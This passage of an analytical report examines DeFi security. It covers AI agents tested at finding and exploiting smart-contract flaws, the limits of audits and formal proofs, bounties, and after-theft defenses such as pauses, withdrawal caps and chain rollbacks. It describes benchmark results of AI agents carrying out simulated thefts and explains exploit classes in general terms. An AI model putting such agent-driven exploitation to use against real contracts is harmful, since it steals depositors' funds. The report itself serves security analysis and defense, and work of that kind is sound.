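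The testers then gave the agent written guidance based on the same 20 thefts, and it succeeded at 14. In the failed cases it always identified the flaw, but it often gave up because it wrongly calculated that the attack would be unprofitable. It became more persistent and succeeded more often when the testers lowered the required profit from $10,000 to $100. An attacker can also write guidance from past thefts and change the instructions, so part of the gap between two and 14 may be fairly easy to close.

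The live scan had no such leak, because on October 3 nobody had yet exploited the flaws the agents found. This makes the scan stronger evidence than its two finds alone would suggest.

The most striking disagreement is between Mythos Preview, which scored 12 out of 12, and the agents that Peng and colleagues tested in early March 2026, which failed completely. Those agents had up to six hours to attempt each theft, but they mostly read code without settling on a plan, or gave up after several failed transactions.

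Better models explain some of the difference. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 of 41 cases on ExploitBench, a test that uses flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. No other model did so in any case with the same setup. But the contract tests also differed in difficulty. Mythos Preview had eight attempts and a million units of currency, while the agents in the March test had to prepare the tokens for the attack themselves. Nobody has run the same models through both contract tests, so it is unclear how much of the jump from 0% to 100% is due to skill.

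Nobody appears to have repeated the live scan with a 2026 model either. Newer models would probably find more. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a document on the models' abilities and risks, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cybersecurity tests covered. But the card's examples involve browsers and other ordinary software, so they don't show what the model could earn from contracts.

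If a newer model found ten times as many flaws of the same size in the same 2,849 contracts, it would extract about $37,000, which is more than the scan cost but tiny compared with recorded thefts. But in a scan of contracts that each hold millions of dollars, a single successful exploit could yield more than a thousand times what the agents found in 2025.

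## How much do audits and AI auditing remove?

Developers can run agents like these on their own code before launch and can also pay human auditors to check it. Auditors have reported thousands of serious flaws, but how much theft they prevented is much less clear, because nobody seems to have compared audited protocols with similar unaudited ones.

### What each kind of check can miss

An audit covers an agreed list of files in one version of the code, so it does not cover later changes. Beyer (2026) points out in *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* that auditors do not normally look at how a team stores its keys, hosts its website or chooses its software suppliers. OpenZeppelin blamed most of the thefts of 2025 on stolen credentials, operational failures and code that teams shipped between audits, according to CryptoPotato's *AI Coding Agents Have Made All DeFi Unsafe, Security Expert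 Says*. When Hacken reviewed teams' fixes for the flaws it had reported, it found a new medium-severity flaw in the fix in one review out of three.

In an audit contest, a team opens its code to independent auditors, who compete to find flaws within a fixed period. This brings in more people, but the code keeps changing after the contest ends. A bug bounty can stay open for as long as the protocol runs, and the team pays only for results, but it covers only the contracts the team lists. When teams move to a new version, they usually drop the old contracts from both audits and bounty programs, even if those contracts still hold deposits, as Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* (2026) notes.

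Other checks are automatic. A fuzzer sends a contract huge numbers of random requests and flags any that break a rule the programmers wrote. For the savings pool from the first section, a good rule would be that no member receives more than their own balance. A fuzzer would find a violation almost immediately, because nearly any large withdrawal request breaks that rule. It is less likely to find a theft that requires one particular sequence of ten steps. Formal verification covers such rare cases too, because it proves that the rule holds for every possible request.

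Neither fuzzing nor formal proof can detect violations of a rule that nobody wrote down. Suppose the savings pool's programmers had only required that the pool never pay out more than it holds. The faulty contract satisfies this rule, so the fuzzer would find nothing and the proof would succeed.

### How much does a second review add?

If each reviewer finds a given flaw with probability *q*, and *k* reviewers work independently, the share of flaws that all of them miss is

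*(1 − q)ᵏ*

With *q* at 70%, one reviewer leaves 30% of the flaws, two leave 9% and three leave 2.7%.

Real reviewers tend to struggle with the same flaws. Suppose that 20% of flaws are invisible to every reviewer of a certain kind, and that each reviewer independently finds 87.5% of the rest. Each one still finds 70% of all flaws, but two together miss about 21%, and adding more reviewers of that kind cannot bring the share missed below 20%.

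Hacken's audits give a rough idea of what this means for whole protocols. In the first quarter of 2026, its auditors found an average of 1.71 serious flaws (rated critical or high) per DeFi audit. If that was 70% of the total, the code started with 2.44 serious flaws on average. If flaws are scattered at random, and *m* is the average number left, the share of protocols with at least one remaining flaw is *1 − e^(−m)*:

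| Reviews | Protocols still flawed, independent reviewers | Protocols still flawed, shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% |
| One | 52% | 52% |
| Two | 20% | 40% |
| Three | 6% | 39% |

The first review removes 70% of the flaws but still leaves just over half of the protocols with at least one flaw. A second review protects many more protocols if the reviewers miss different flaws, but a third adds almost nothing if they miss the same ones. The real danger is lower than the table shows, because attackers can't use every flaw that an auditor rates as serious, but the pattern would be similar with fewer flaws.

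Reviews also add up only if they cover the same code. Centrifuge, a protocol for tokenized financial assets, told Hacken that it keeps its core contracts permanently unchanged and identical on nine blockchains, so all 27 of its security reviews still apply. Prices, fees and transfer rules are in a smaller outer layer, and only that layer needs review for a new product.

AI agents tend to miss the same flaws. Peng and colleagues ran eight agents on their 22 fresh incidents, with detection rates between 30% and 65%, and all eight missed the same four flaws. If the agents had missed flaws independently, the chance of all eight missing a given one would have been about 0.3%, and there would probably have been no shared misses. Four of the agents used the same model, GPT-5.3-Codex, at different levels of effort, but counting it only once raises the expected number of shared misses to just 0.6.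 Combining agents still helped, since the eight together found 18 of the 22 flaws, while the best single agent found 13 of the 20 on which it was graded.

Shared blind spots protect a defender who uses the same AI model as the attacker, at least for a while. Suppose that contracts across the market contain 1,000 flaws, and that a model can't detect 200 of them and finds 87.5% of the other 800 in each run. Defenders run it once and repair what it finds, which leaves 300 flaws. An attacker with an equally good but unrelated tool would find 210 of these, while an attacker with the same model would find about 88. If the defenders had run the model three times, the attacker using that model would find only one or two.

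However, the 200 hidden flaws remain. If a newer model can detect half of them, an attacker who waited for it can find about 100 flaws in code that passed every earlier check. Teams can run the newer model too, but that only helps if they run it before the attacker does and can still change the code.

### Do thieves rob audited protocols less often?

Hacken reports that six of the 28 projects that lost money to code exploits in the first quarter of 2026 had been audited. They lost $6.3 million on average, compared with $4.3 million for the four projects that Hacken knew to be unaudited. Hacken did not know whether the other 18 had been audited. Together, those 18 and the four unaudited projects lost $48.5 million, or an average of $2.2 million each.

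With groups this small, a single theft can reverse the comparison. Truebit lost $26.4 million, more than the unaudited group's total of $17.2 million, so Hacken must have counted it as either audited or unknown. If Hacken counted it as audited, the other five audited projects lost an average of $2.3 million, about half the average for unaudited ones.

Hacken's most striking example is Resolv Labs, which lost $25 million despite 18 audits. A thief broke into Resolv's cloud account, stole the key that authorized new stablecoins, and created 80 million of them in exchange for about $200,000. The contracts worked as their programmers had intended, so another search for coding mistakes would probably not have helped. An auditor might still have recommended a limit on how many coins one key could create per hour, which Hacken says would have greatly reduced the loss.

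Even perfect records of the 28 projects would not show whether audits work, because that depends on how many audited and unaudited projects were *not* robbed. Here are two imaginary markets that would both produce six audited victims and 22 unaudited ones:

| | Audited protocols | Share robbed | Unaudited protocols | Share robbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market A | 600 | 1% | 200 | 11% |
| Market B | 50 | 12% | 2,200 | 1% |

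Audits look very effective in market A and harmful in market B. Comparing theft rates between audited and unaudited protocols also requires accounting for how much money each group holds. If audited protocols hold ten times as much, they attract more and better thieves, so audits could be preventing a lot of theft even if both groups have the same theft rate.

Hacken found a public record of an audit for 377 of 1,427 cryptocurrency projects, or 26%. Among the 28 exploited projects, the audited share could be between 21% and 86%, depending on how many of the 18 projects whose audit status is unknown had an audit. A share of 21% would suggest that audits help slightly, while 86% would suggest that thieves strongly prefer audited projects. Many of the exploited projects may not be comparable to Hacken's 1,427, which all had a market value above $1 million.

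Beyer used the archive of the news site rekt.news to study 218 thefts between January 2022 and March 2026, and found that 105 of them (48%) hit protocols with at least one public audit. The share fell from 70% in 2023 to 29% in 2025. Audits could have become better at preventing thefts, but the share could also have fallen because searching for vulnerabilities became cheaper, making small, unaudited protocols worth attacking, or because more projects launched without an audit.

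Beyer argues that these figures do not show that audits fail, because nine of the 12 largest thefts from audited protocols had causes that a conventional audit doesn't cover. That count seems too generous, since only eight fit the description. The other four include the lending protocol Rari, which lost $80 million through reentrancy, one of the best-known mistakes in smart contracts. A contract with this flaw sends out money before updating its records, so the recipient can ask for the same money again. Even those eight include Beanstalk, where the thief borrowed enough voting tokens to take control of the protocol, a weakness that a careful reader of the code might well have noticed.

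The list also leaves out the $128 million Balancer theft, which would have ranked seventh. That theft is strong evidence that several audits can miss an expensive flaw in the code itself.

Hacken likewise says that thieves robbed 14 audited projects in the second quarter of 2026, and that every loss fell outside what an audit covers. It counts deprecated contracts as outside, which makes the claim easier to support. One of its examples is an old vault run by Thetanuts, where a thief exploited a mistake in a redemption formula. Hacken says nobody had reviewed the logic since the original audit, so the original auditors presumably saw the formula and missed the mistake. Hacken and Beyer's employer, Oak Security, both sell audits, so they benefit if customers blame losses on scope rather than on auditors.

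A better study would match audited and unaudited protocols by age, type and deposits, then compare how much each group lost to code exploits per dollar deposited. The closest study Beyer cites tested five automated security tools against 127 major attacks and found that the tools would have prevented only a minority of them. That result is weak evidence about human auditors, or about AI agents, which can follow a protocol's logic much better than those older tools.

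The best evidence that audits work is what auditors find. Beyer collected the public reports of 22 auditing companies and counted 4,098 findings of critical or high severity over the same four years. Most could probably never have led to a theft, but even if only one in 20 could have, auditors would have prevented about 205 thefts, nearly as many as the 218 that happened.

The reports also show that new code still has serious flaws. Beyer's figures imply about 570 serious findings in 2022, 1,190 in 2024 and 980 in 2025. Much of the increase came from more companies publishing their reports, so it does not mean that programmers got worse. Reentrancy fell from about 6% of all findings to 3%, while flaws in how contracts are set up or upgraded rose from 4% to 11%, and flaws in how they obtain prices rose from 2% to between 6% and 7%. Programmers seem to have learned to avoid an old mistake while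 making others that newer designs made possible.

### How many flaws do AI auditors find?

In February 2026, OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the auditing company OtterSec released EVMbench, a test based on 120 flaws from past audit contests. An AI agent reads a project's code and writes a report, and another AI model checks which of the known flaws the report identifies. The best agent found 45.6% of them. In a separate task, the best agent exploited 72.2% of a selected subset, and the EVMbench paper concluded that finding flaws was the main obstacle for agents.

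Peng and colleagues repeated the detection test with 26 combinations of models, settings and supporting software. The best combination found 47.5% of the flaws and the second best found 37.5%. Changing only the supporting software moved a model's score by up to five percentage points. About 36 of the 40 projects dated from before August 2025, so the published audit results could have been in the training data of many of the models.

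These scores don't show how AI agents compare with human auditors. The list of correct answers consists of flaws that people reported, so those people as a group would score 100%. An agent gets no credit for a real flaw that they all missed. It also loses nothing for false alarms, so it could raise its score by reporting everything that looks suspicious.

CyberChainBench, Huang and colleagues' test based on past thefts, also has a detection task. The agent gets little more than the contract's address and must name the faulty function and the type of flaw. The best agent, built on GPT-5.5, got both right in 37.5% of the 541 cases. It named the right function in 50.8%, which might often be enough for a programmer to spot the mistake.

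Memorization probably inflated these results. On thefts from 2025 onward, which came after the models' training data ended, Claude Opus 4.7's detection score fell from 36.3% to 20.9%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 39.1% to 26.7%. Opus 4.7's exploitation score fell by only about six points. Huang and colleagues suggest that published accounts of a theft help models name the flaw more than they help them write a working exploit. On unfamiliar code, models from the spring of 2026 found roughly a quarter of the flaws under strict scoring. Later models would probably do better.

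AI audits have also found flaws in live systems that people had checked for years. In 2026, Taylor Hornby, a security engineer at Shielded Labs, used an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 to look for flaws in Zcash, a blockchain for private payments. According to Finance.ua's *Експерти*, the agent helped him find a critical flaw that had been there for about four years. The flaw, which the developers have since fixed, could have let someone secretly create counterfeit coins in one of the network's main private pools. Zcash isn't a DeFi protocol, but the case shows that an AI audit can protect money long after launch if someone still maintains the code.

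### Is it easier to attack than to repair?

The best scores that Huang and colleagues highlight are 43.7% for exploiting flaws and only 23.4% for repairing them. This looks like an advantage for attackers, but the tasks differ in several ways:

| | Find | Exploit | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent knows the faulty function and type of flaw | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agent sees the original attack | No | No | Yes |
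| Cases | 541 | 200 | 94 |
| What earns credit | Naming both function and type | Share of the real thief's profit | Stopping the attack without breaking ordinary transactions |
| Best highlighted score | 37.5% | 43.7% | 23.4% |

A real attacker has to find the flaw before exploiting it. If success at finding flaws were unrelated to success at exploiting them, the best agent would do both in about 16% of cases. The true figure is probably higher, because a flaw that is easy to find is often easy to exploit. A defender also has to find the flaw, but can then give it to a programmer who knows the protocol and has more than the 30 minutes each agent got.

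The standard for repairs was also strict: a repair had to stop the attack without breaking legitimate transactions. GPT-5.5 stopped the attack in 47.9% of cases, but about half of those repairs broke transactions that should have worked. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped 98.9% of the attacks but passed only 1.1% of the tests, because most of its repairs also blocked honest users. A team in an emergency might accept such a repair for a few hours.

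Results on other code were much better. Peng and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 repaired 90.2% of the flaws in EVMbench when told which mechanism was broken. How well agents repair code therefore seems to depend heavily on the code and on how thoroughly the testers check that everything else still works.

The change between model generations is more worrying for defenders. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, the exploitation score in Huang and colleagues' test rose from 17.5% to 43.7%, while successful repairs fell from 23 to 22 out of 94. (GPT-5.2's repair score of 24.5% is slightly above the highlighted best. Another table gives it as 17.5%, which must be an error, since no whole number out of 94 gives that percentage.) Two models from one company are weak evidence of a trend, but these results don't suggest that AI is improving at repairs as fast as at attacks.

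Only 153 of the 541 robbed contracts had logic that the team could replace. For the other 388, or 72%, finding the flaw after launch would at best have let someone move the money. Developers can rewrite any line before launch, so an AI audit is much more useful then than after launch.

### Who pays for the search?

A team with a lot of money at stake can afford many reviews, but for a small team an audit may cost more than the loss it prevents. Suppose a protocol holds $50,000 and has a 5% chance of losing it all to a flaw that a $20,000 audit would catch. The audit would prevent an expected loss of only $2,500, so it isn't worth buying. A $3 scan that catches the flaw a third of the time is worth running, because it prevents an expected loss of over $800. By lowering the cost of finding flaws, such scans make small contracts worth defending, but also worth attacking.

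Zellic, a company that audits smart contracts, built an AI auditor called V12. It wrote in October 2025 that it wanted V12 to be at least as good as the worst auditing companies, so that teams with little money would depend less on them. It also warned that the best people still far outperformed the best AI systems. Models have improved a great deal since then, and even a mediocre AI auditor would help the many projects that have no auditor. Hacken found no audit on record for about three quarters of the projects it tracks, although some may have had a private one.

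Abandoned contracts are a harder problem because nobody is responsible for running even a $3 scan. If 100 depositors have $500 each in an old contract, each would gain from the scan, but most don't know they should run it and couldn't repair the contract anyway. A thief whose scan finds an exploitable flaw can take the full $50,000.

Bug bounties are meant to attract outsiders to this work, but they usually pay far less than a thief could take. With a 10% bounty, someone who finds a flaw exposing $1 million can earn $100,000 legally or try to steal the full amount. Many people will take the bounty to avoid the cost of laundering and the risk of prison, but someone beyond the reach of the police has less reason to take it. Because bounties are low, thieves can also afford to scan many contracts that honest searchers can't, as Gervais and Zhou's break-even figures showed.

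Victims sometimes offer far more after a theft. In June 2026, the operator of a trading bot that had lost as much as $15 million offered the thief a 50% bounty, according to Hacken. Few protocols could promise that much in advance, because the money at risk belongs to depositors and the team usually has to pay a bounty from its own funds. Half of a $100 million pool could be more than the team has ever earned.

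Bounty programs also have to cope with large numbers of AI-written reports. A team could require a working demonstration of each theft on a private copy of the blockchain. This would remove most false reports, but also some true ones, and honest searchers who can find a flaw but can't exploit it would go unpaid. In Huang and colleagues' test, even the best agent reproduced less than half of the real thief's profit on average, although it was given the flaw's location.

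### What can a proof rule out?

Unlike an audit, a proof doesn't lose value when better AI models appear. If the savings pool's programmers have proved that no member can withdraw more than their own balance, a newer model can't find a way to do it, provided the proof's assumptions about the blockchain and the programming tools are right. An audit shows only that certain people or models looked for a way and didn't find one.

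Of the 541 thefts that Huang and colleagues classified, 32% exploited mistakes in a contract's own accounting, 18% missing restrictions on who may do what, 17% failure to check inputs, and 9% reentrancy. Programmers could in principle have prevented the thefts in these categories, about 76% of the total, by writing a rule that forbade the theft and proving that the contract obeyed it. That figure is a rough upper limit, because someone would have had to think of the right rule every time, and it is a share of cases rather than of money.

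CryptoPotato reports that Buterin expects developers to use AI to write both the code and the proof that it is correct. If the same model also writes the rules that the proof checks the code against, it may misunderstand what the contract is for and write a wrong rule that matches the wrong code. The proof would then succeed even though the contract is wrong. Having a person or a different model write the rules separately would reduce this risk, because they would be less likely to make the same mistake. A person can also check the rules more easily than the code, because a contract with thousands of lines of code may need only a few dozen rules.

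Price manipulation, which made up most of the remaining cases, is harder to rule out because the flaw involves something outside the contract. The savings pool lent against a token priced on a small exchange. Its programmers could have proved that the pool never lends more than 80% of the price reported to it, but that proof would still be correct after a thief had pushed up the price and emptied the pool.

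## Can monitoring and rescue keep money from attackers?

On August 30, 2026, a thief robbed the lending protocol Tectonic by pushing up the price of a thinly traded token and borrowing against it, much as in the savings pool example. The thief borrowed $120.4 million but kept only $9.2 million, because the operators of the Cronos blockchain, on which Tectonic runs, erased almost two hours of the blockchain's history.

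Defenders can therefore save money after an attacker has found a flaw, and sometimes even after the theft, but they usually save little of it. In the first half of 2026, about a tenth of the stolen value was recovered. The rate was much higher in the following quarter, almost entirely because of Tectonic and one other case.

### How much time do defenders get?

Each defense has to act at a different moment, and different people control it:

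| Defense | When it has to act | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a pending attack | Within seconds, before the network accepts it | Anyone who can see it coming |
| Pause switch | Before the money has left the protocol | Key holders or a committee |
| Withdrawal limit | At once, to give people time to react | The contract applies it and the team sets it |
| Delay on changes | In the hours or days before a change takes effect | Token holders or a committee with a veto |
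| White-hat rescue | Before the theft, or before the next one | Anyone who knows the flaw |
| Stablecoin freeze | Before the thief swaps the tokens | The issuer |
| Reversal of history | Before the money leaves the blockchain | Most of the blockchain's operators |

Most rescues need a warning from monitoring software, which watches transactions for signs of an attack. But the warning often comes too late, because a single transaction can contain a whole attack, as in flash-loan attacks. The blockchain carries out either all of a transaction's steps or none, so nobody can intervene partway through.

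Zhou and colleagues found in 2022 that 103 of the attacks they studied, or 56%, left an interval between preparation and attack. The attacker typically put a contract on the ledger before using it, so defenders could in principle have read it and worked out the plan. For attacks on a protocol's design, the interval averaged about an hour. Zhou and colleagues knew of no tool that could use this time, and suggested that attackers might therefore see no need to hurry.

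*On-Chain Decentralized Learning and Cost-Effective Inference for DeFi Attack Mitigation* (2025) analyzed 298 attacks and found that 71.2% ran within a single transaction, which leaves 29% with an interval in which defenders could try to intervene. The drop from the earlier survey's 56% probably overstates the change, because that survey also included stolen keys and scams, which can take several steps.

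Attackers have also become harder to see. A transaction normally waits in a public queue before it enters the ledger, but its sender can pass it privately to the companies that assemble new blocks of transactions. *Demystifying Private Transactions and Their Impact in PoW and PoS Ethereum* (2025) found that the share of attacks using private transactions rose from 11% before Ethereum changed its method of agreeing on the ledger in 2022 to 41% afterwards.

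FlashGuard, a system described in *Protecting DeFi Platforms against Non-Price Flash Loan Attacks* (2025), detects a pending attack in 150 milliseconds on average and disrupts it before it can run. That is fast enough to stop an attack in the public queue, but speed doesn't help against one that never appears there.

White hats face the same problem when they try to front-run a thief by copying the pending theft and paying a higher fee to go first. *BACKRUNNER* (2024) examined 54 attacks from January 2023 to May 2024 and concluded that front-running no longer worked well, partly because many attackers avoided the public queue. The researchers also staged a public attack on $3,000 of their own money. Rival bots bid against each other to copy it, and *BACKRUNNER* reports that such bidding wars greatly reduce what a rescuer can save.

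The researchers were more optimistic about back-running, in which a rescuer acts immediately after the first theft and takes the funds that are still exposed. They estimated that this could have saved more than $246 million across 50 attacks. The estimate assumes a reliable source of warnings, so it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

False alarms make it risky to let software act alone. A monitor that checks a million transactions a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000 would raise 100 false alarms daily, and a protocol that paused for each one would hardly ever be open. FlashGuard's mistakes do less harm because it blocks only the suspicious transaction, but an honest user's payment may still fail.

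### Pausing a protocol

In the 2022 survey, 87 of 183 victims had an emergency stop, or pause switch, but only 51 used it within 48 hours. Just one paused within the first hour, and 25 did so within six. Zhou and colleagues' statistical model associated a faster response with smaller losses, but found no strong evidence that merely having a pause switch or an audit reduced them. (A simpler comparison in the same survey favored audits: attackers had hit 4% of audited protocols and 15% of unaudited ones. It did not adjust for size or age.)

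Some teams still respond slowly to attacks. When a thief attacked a vault run by the asset manager K3 Capital, copycats joined in and emptied it within minutes, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise*. K3 Capital paused the vault 40 minutes after the first transactions. The team behind TMXTribe, an exchange built on copied code, never paused the exchange. It lost $1.4 million over 36 hours while the team upgraded contracts and offered the thief a bounty, according to Rekt's *Blockchain Security Brief*.

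THORChain, which swaps tokens between blockchains, had an automatic check that compared what the network held with what it owed. The check halted trading within minutes of a theft in the first half of 2026, but the thief still took $10.7 million.

Venus, Chainalysis's example of better protection, also responded quickly. On September 2, 2025, a large user named Kuan Sun approved a malicious transaction through a fake version of Zoom, giving an attacker control of about $13 million. Venus paused 20 minutes later and recovered the money in under 12 hours, according to The Block's *Venus Protocol returns $11 million in crypto to phishing victim* (2025).

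Venus succeeded because the money had not left its platform. Rekt's *Phished Founder, Liquidated Thief* explains that the thief had used Sun's assets as collateral inside Venus, so token holders could vote to force the sale of the thief's position. They also froze $3 million that the thief controlled, which left the thief with a net loss. They could not have recovered the money if the thief had moved it all to another blockchain in the first 20 minutes.

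Monitoring helped less than the speed of the recovery suggests. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise* (2025) reports that Venus and the monitoring service Hexagate noticed suspicious activity 18 hours before the attack, but this warning evidently did not prevent it. The thief deceived a user instead of exploiting Venus's code, so the case is weak evidence about how well teams can respond to code exploits.

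### Limits and delays

A withdrawal limit works even if everyone is asleep. If a contract releases at most *L* dollars an hour and the team needs *T* hours to react, a thief who must use ordinary withdrawals can take no more than

*L × T*

The Liquid Network had no limit low enough to contain the attack of September 6, 2026. Liquid is a separate blockchain whose tokens stand for bitcoin that a federation of companies holds in reserve. To redeem tokens, a user asks the federation for bitcoin, and 11 of its 15 signers must approve. The attacker created about 4,000 unbacked tokens at 13:53 UTC, and at 14:28 the federation paid out about 4,000 bitcoin, worth $320 million. The signers approved the payment because their software accepted the fake tokens as genuine, according to TRM Labs' *2026’s Biggest Hack To Date* (2026).

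There were warning signs. The attacker had practiced on Liquid for a day, according to Bitquery's *Liquid Network hack*. Software run by mempool.space, a member of Liquid's federation, rejected the block involved, while Blockstream, which develops Liquid's technology, accepted it. But Liquid didn't publicly confirm the hack until around 4:25 p.m. in New York, six hours after the payout, according to Protos' *How 4,000 BTC walked out of Blockstream's Liquid Network*.

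If Liquid had capped hourly withdrawals at 5% of its reserves, or 210 bitcoin, the attacker would have received about 1,260 bitcoin instead of 4,000, even if the federation had taken the full six hours to react. Liquid did have a delay of about 56 days on an emergency route that needs only two of three backup keys, but the attacker used the ordinary route.

Some similar networks delay withdrawals. Gizmodo (2026) mentions Rootstock and a design called Drivechains, which give operators more time to spot a suspicious withdrawal. After an attack on Shibarium, another network, its developers made the delay on withdrawing staked tokens (those locked up to help run the network) about 30 times longer, according to Digital Money Box's *Shibarium Reboots After $4M Hack, Pledges User Refunds*. These delays also make honest users wait, which they will dislike most in a panic, when everyone wants to withdraw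 at once.

Timelocks, which delay changes to a protocol, protect against a different attack, where someone gains control of its rules. SlowMist recorded a case in which an attacker spent about $1,800 on voting tokens of the lending protocol Moonwell. Within 11 minutes, the attacker had proposed handing control of seven lending markets to a malicious contract and gathered enough votes for the proposal to count. About $1.08 million was at stake. But voting stayed open for days, and opponents took the lead.

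A timelock does not stop a thief from exploiting code that is already running. It can even help the thief, because a team that finds a flaw must wait for its fix to take effect unless it has an emergency exception.

### When a repair or a theft gives the flaw away

Defenders often have to act in public. Anyone can compare the old version of a program with the repaired one to find the flaw, which is much easier than searching from scratch, and AI models make it easier still. If some copies of the program are still unrepaired, or a timelock is delaying the repair, an attacker can use the flaw in the meantime.

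This may have happened to Liquid. Its public code log shows several repairs to the relevant checks in the first week of September, just before the theft, but Protos could not confirm that any of them addressed the flaw the attacker used. Developers of the cryptocurrency Litecoin were more careful. When they found in March 2026 that someone had used a flaw to withdraw about 85,000 litecoin, they initially gave the repair only to miners, the operators who add new entries to the ledger (*Litecoin MWEB Security Incident Postmortem*, 2026). This reduces the number of people who can study a repair before it takes effect.

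A theft also reveals the flaw, which puts every contract with the same code in danger. On July 20, 2023, thieves robbed the token projects Utopia and FFIST through an identical function. *DeFiScreener* (2026) points out that defenders had seven hours between the two thefts to search for copies and protect FFIST. AI should be good at this kind of search, since the flawed code is already known. But attackers can run the same search, and they don't need to find someone with authority to pause the contract.

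### Freezing tokens and reversing history

Once stolen stablecoins have left the protocol, they can be frozen only if the issuer is willing. In April 2026, Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, would not freeze the tokens stolen from Drift without a court order or a request from law enforcement. Even a willing issuer has to act before the thief swaps the tokens for something nobody can freeze, such as ether. Global Ledger's *2025 Laundering Race Report* (2026) found that in about 76% of 2025's hacks, the thief moved funds before anyone publicly reported the theft, in one case two seconds after the theft.

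After the $293 million Kelp DAO theft, the Security Council of Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, temporarily replaced one of Arbitrum's core contracts so that it could transfer funds as if it controlled the thieves' address. The council moved $71 million, about a quarter of the stolen money, out of the thieves' reach and then restored the original contract. Bloomberg's *Hackers Behind $300 Million Crypto Theft Now Laundering Loot* (2026) reports that the thieves moved another $175 million into new wallets and stepped up their laundering shortly after Arbitrum acted.

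Cronos's validators, the operators who agree on new entries in its ledger, halted the network after the Tectonic theft and restarted it from the last block before the attack. The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026) reports that they discarded 114 minutes of the ledger's history and undid $111.2 million of the borrowing, but $9.19 million had already moved to other networks.

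The Cronos team spotted the attack about 36 minutes after it happened, so more than an hour must have passed before the validators stopped the network. The thief could have moved much more of the $120.4 million in that time, and one who had planned the exit as carefully as the attack might have kept most of it.

Few blockchains could do the same. Cronos has only 33 validators, all invited, according to Protos' *Crypto.com-promoted Tectonic forces Cronos to halt, rewind*. *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit* (Daodu, 2026) argues that Bitcoin and Ethereum couldn't. Ethereum did undo the 2016 theft from a fund called The DAO, when most of its operators adopted new rules, but it was then a year old and had almost no DeFi. Today a reversal would also cancel an enormous number of unrelated trades. Even on Cronos, the rewind erased every honest transaction from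 those 114 minutes, and the team was still sorting out balances with exchanges and bridges a week later.

### How much money comes back?

Sypalo and Syrotin (2026), in *Crypto Hacks H1 2026*, a study for the tracing company Global Ledger, found that the average time from a hack to its public disclosure fell from 37.2 hours in the first half of 2025 to 17.7 hours a year later. Over the same period, the average time from disclosure to the thieves' first deposit at an exchange or a mixer, a service that hides where money came from, grew from 50.8 to 75.5 hours.

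Together, the two intervals average about 88 hours from theft to deposit in 2025 and 93 hours in 2026, assuming that both averages cover similar cases. Thieves hardly slowed down, so the longer gap between disclosure and deposit comes almost entirely from earlier disclosure. That still helps exchanges, which have an extra day to prepare.

Estimates of how much money comes back vary:

| Source and period | Total losses | Returned, frozen or reversed |
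|---|---|---|
| Sypalo and Syrotin, first half of 2025 | not given | 4.6% |
| Global Ledger, all of 2025 | $4.04 billion | about 7% |
| Sypalo and Syrotin, first half of 2026 | $1.32 billion | 10.9% |
| CertiK, first half of 2026 | $1.31 billion | 8.8% |
| Hacken, third quarter of 2026 | $1.18 billion | 33% |

The last two rows use $115.3 million in frozen and returned funds from CertiK (2026) and Hacken's own share for the quarter.

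A few cases account for most of the apparent improvement in the table. In the first half of 2025, the Bybit thieves held most of the stolen money and kept nearly all of it, which lowered the recovery rate. In the first half of 2026, recoveries were about $143 million, or 10.9% of losses. If that total includes Arbitrum's $71 million, about half of it came from one committee's decision, and the rate would have been 5.5% without it.

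Hacken's 33%, about $390 million, depends on even fewer cases. The Cronos validators reversed $111 million, and the Liquid attackers sent back 3,400 bitcoin, worth about $270 million. That leaves roughly $10 million recovered from the quarter's thefts outside Liquid and Tectonic, little more than 1% of the roughly $740 million those victims lost.

The Liquid attackers returned most of the money voluntarily. Four hours after the payout, they attached a message to a bitcoin transaction claiming to be white hats. They insisted that Blockstream repair every copy of the software before they sent money back, which was sensible because another attacker could have used the same flaw. They returned 85% the next day and kept 598.5 bitcoin, then worth about $47 million. Greig (2026) describes the amount they kept as a reward in *‘White hat’ hackers take $47 million bounty after $320 million crypto theft*.

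Blockstream refused to pay a 10% bounty for the return of the rest. CoinTurk's *Liquid saldırganları 82 gün sonra 10 BTC’yi CoinJoin’a taşıdı* reports that the attackers first moved the coins on November 28 and sent 10 bitcoin through transactions that mix many people's payments together. Mixing hides the trail, which white hats would have little reason to do. CoinLab's *Liquid hackers move 598.5 stolen BTC for the first time* (2026) puts the coins' value by then at $35.5 million, down because bitcoin's price had fallen.

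Liquid's users nevertheless have all their money. The Block's *Liquid Network restores full bitcoin backing following $320 million exploit* (2026) reports that Blockstream filled the gap with 600 bitcoin of its own. Similarly, Tether, which issues another stablecoin, put up $127.5 million for Drift's users, and THORChain covered its loss from its own funds. These payments compensated for losses but did not reduce what the attackers took. A forecaster who counted them as recovered money would underestimate what thieves earn.

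Negotiated returns reduce what thieves keep. Sypalo and Syrotin describe three thefts in the first half of 2026, from Resolv Labs, TAC and Rhea Finance, in which the thief accepted about 10% and returned the rest. Hacken puts the Rhea Finance loss at $18.4 million, so that thief would have kept about $1.8 million.

Recovery changes the break-even point for a search less than one might expect. If defenders take back a share *r* of what a thief steals, the smallest contract worth searching rises from *C/p* to

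*C / (p × (1 − r))*

For the AI agent in the first section, that is an increase from $3,000 to about $3,400 if *r* is 10.9%, or $4,500 if *r* is 33%. It would still find plenty of contracts worth searching. The true increase is probably smaller, because committees and validators do not take emergency action over a $50,000 theft.

### Who can be trusted with the switch?

Anyone who can stop or reverse a theft can also misuse that power or make a mistake with it. Rekt complained that Venus had shown how easily a few people could halt a supposedly unstoppable protocol. Most depositors would probably accept a halt to get $13 million back, but a false alarm could also lock up their money for 12 hours.

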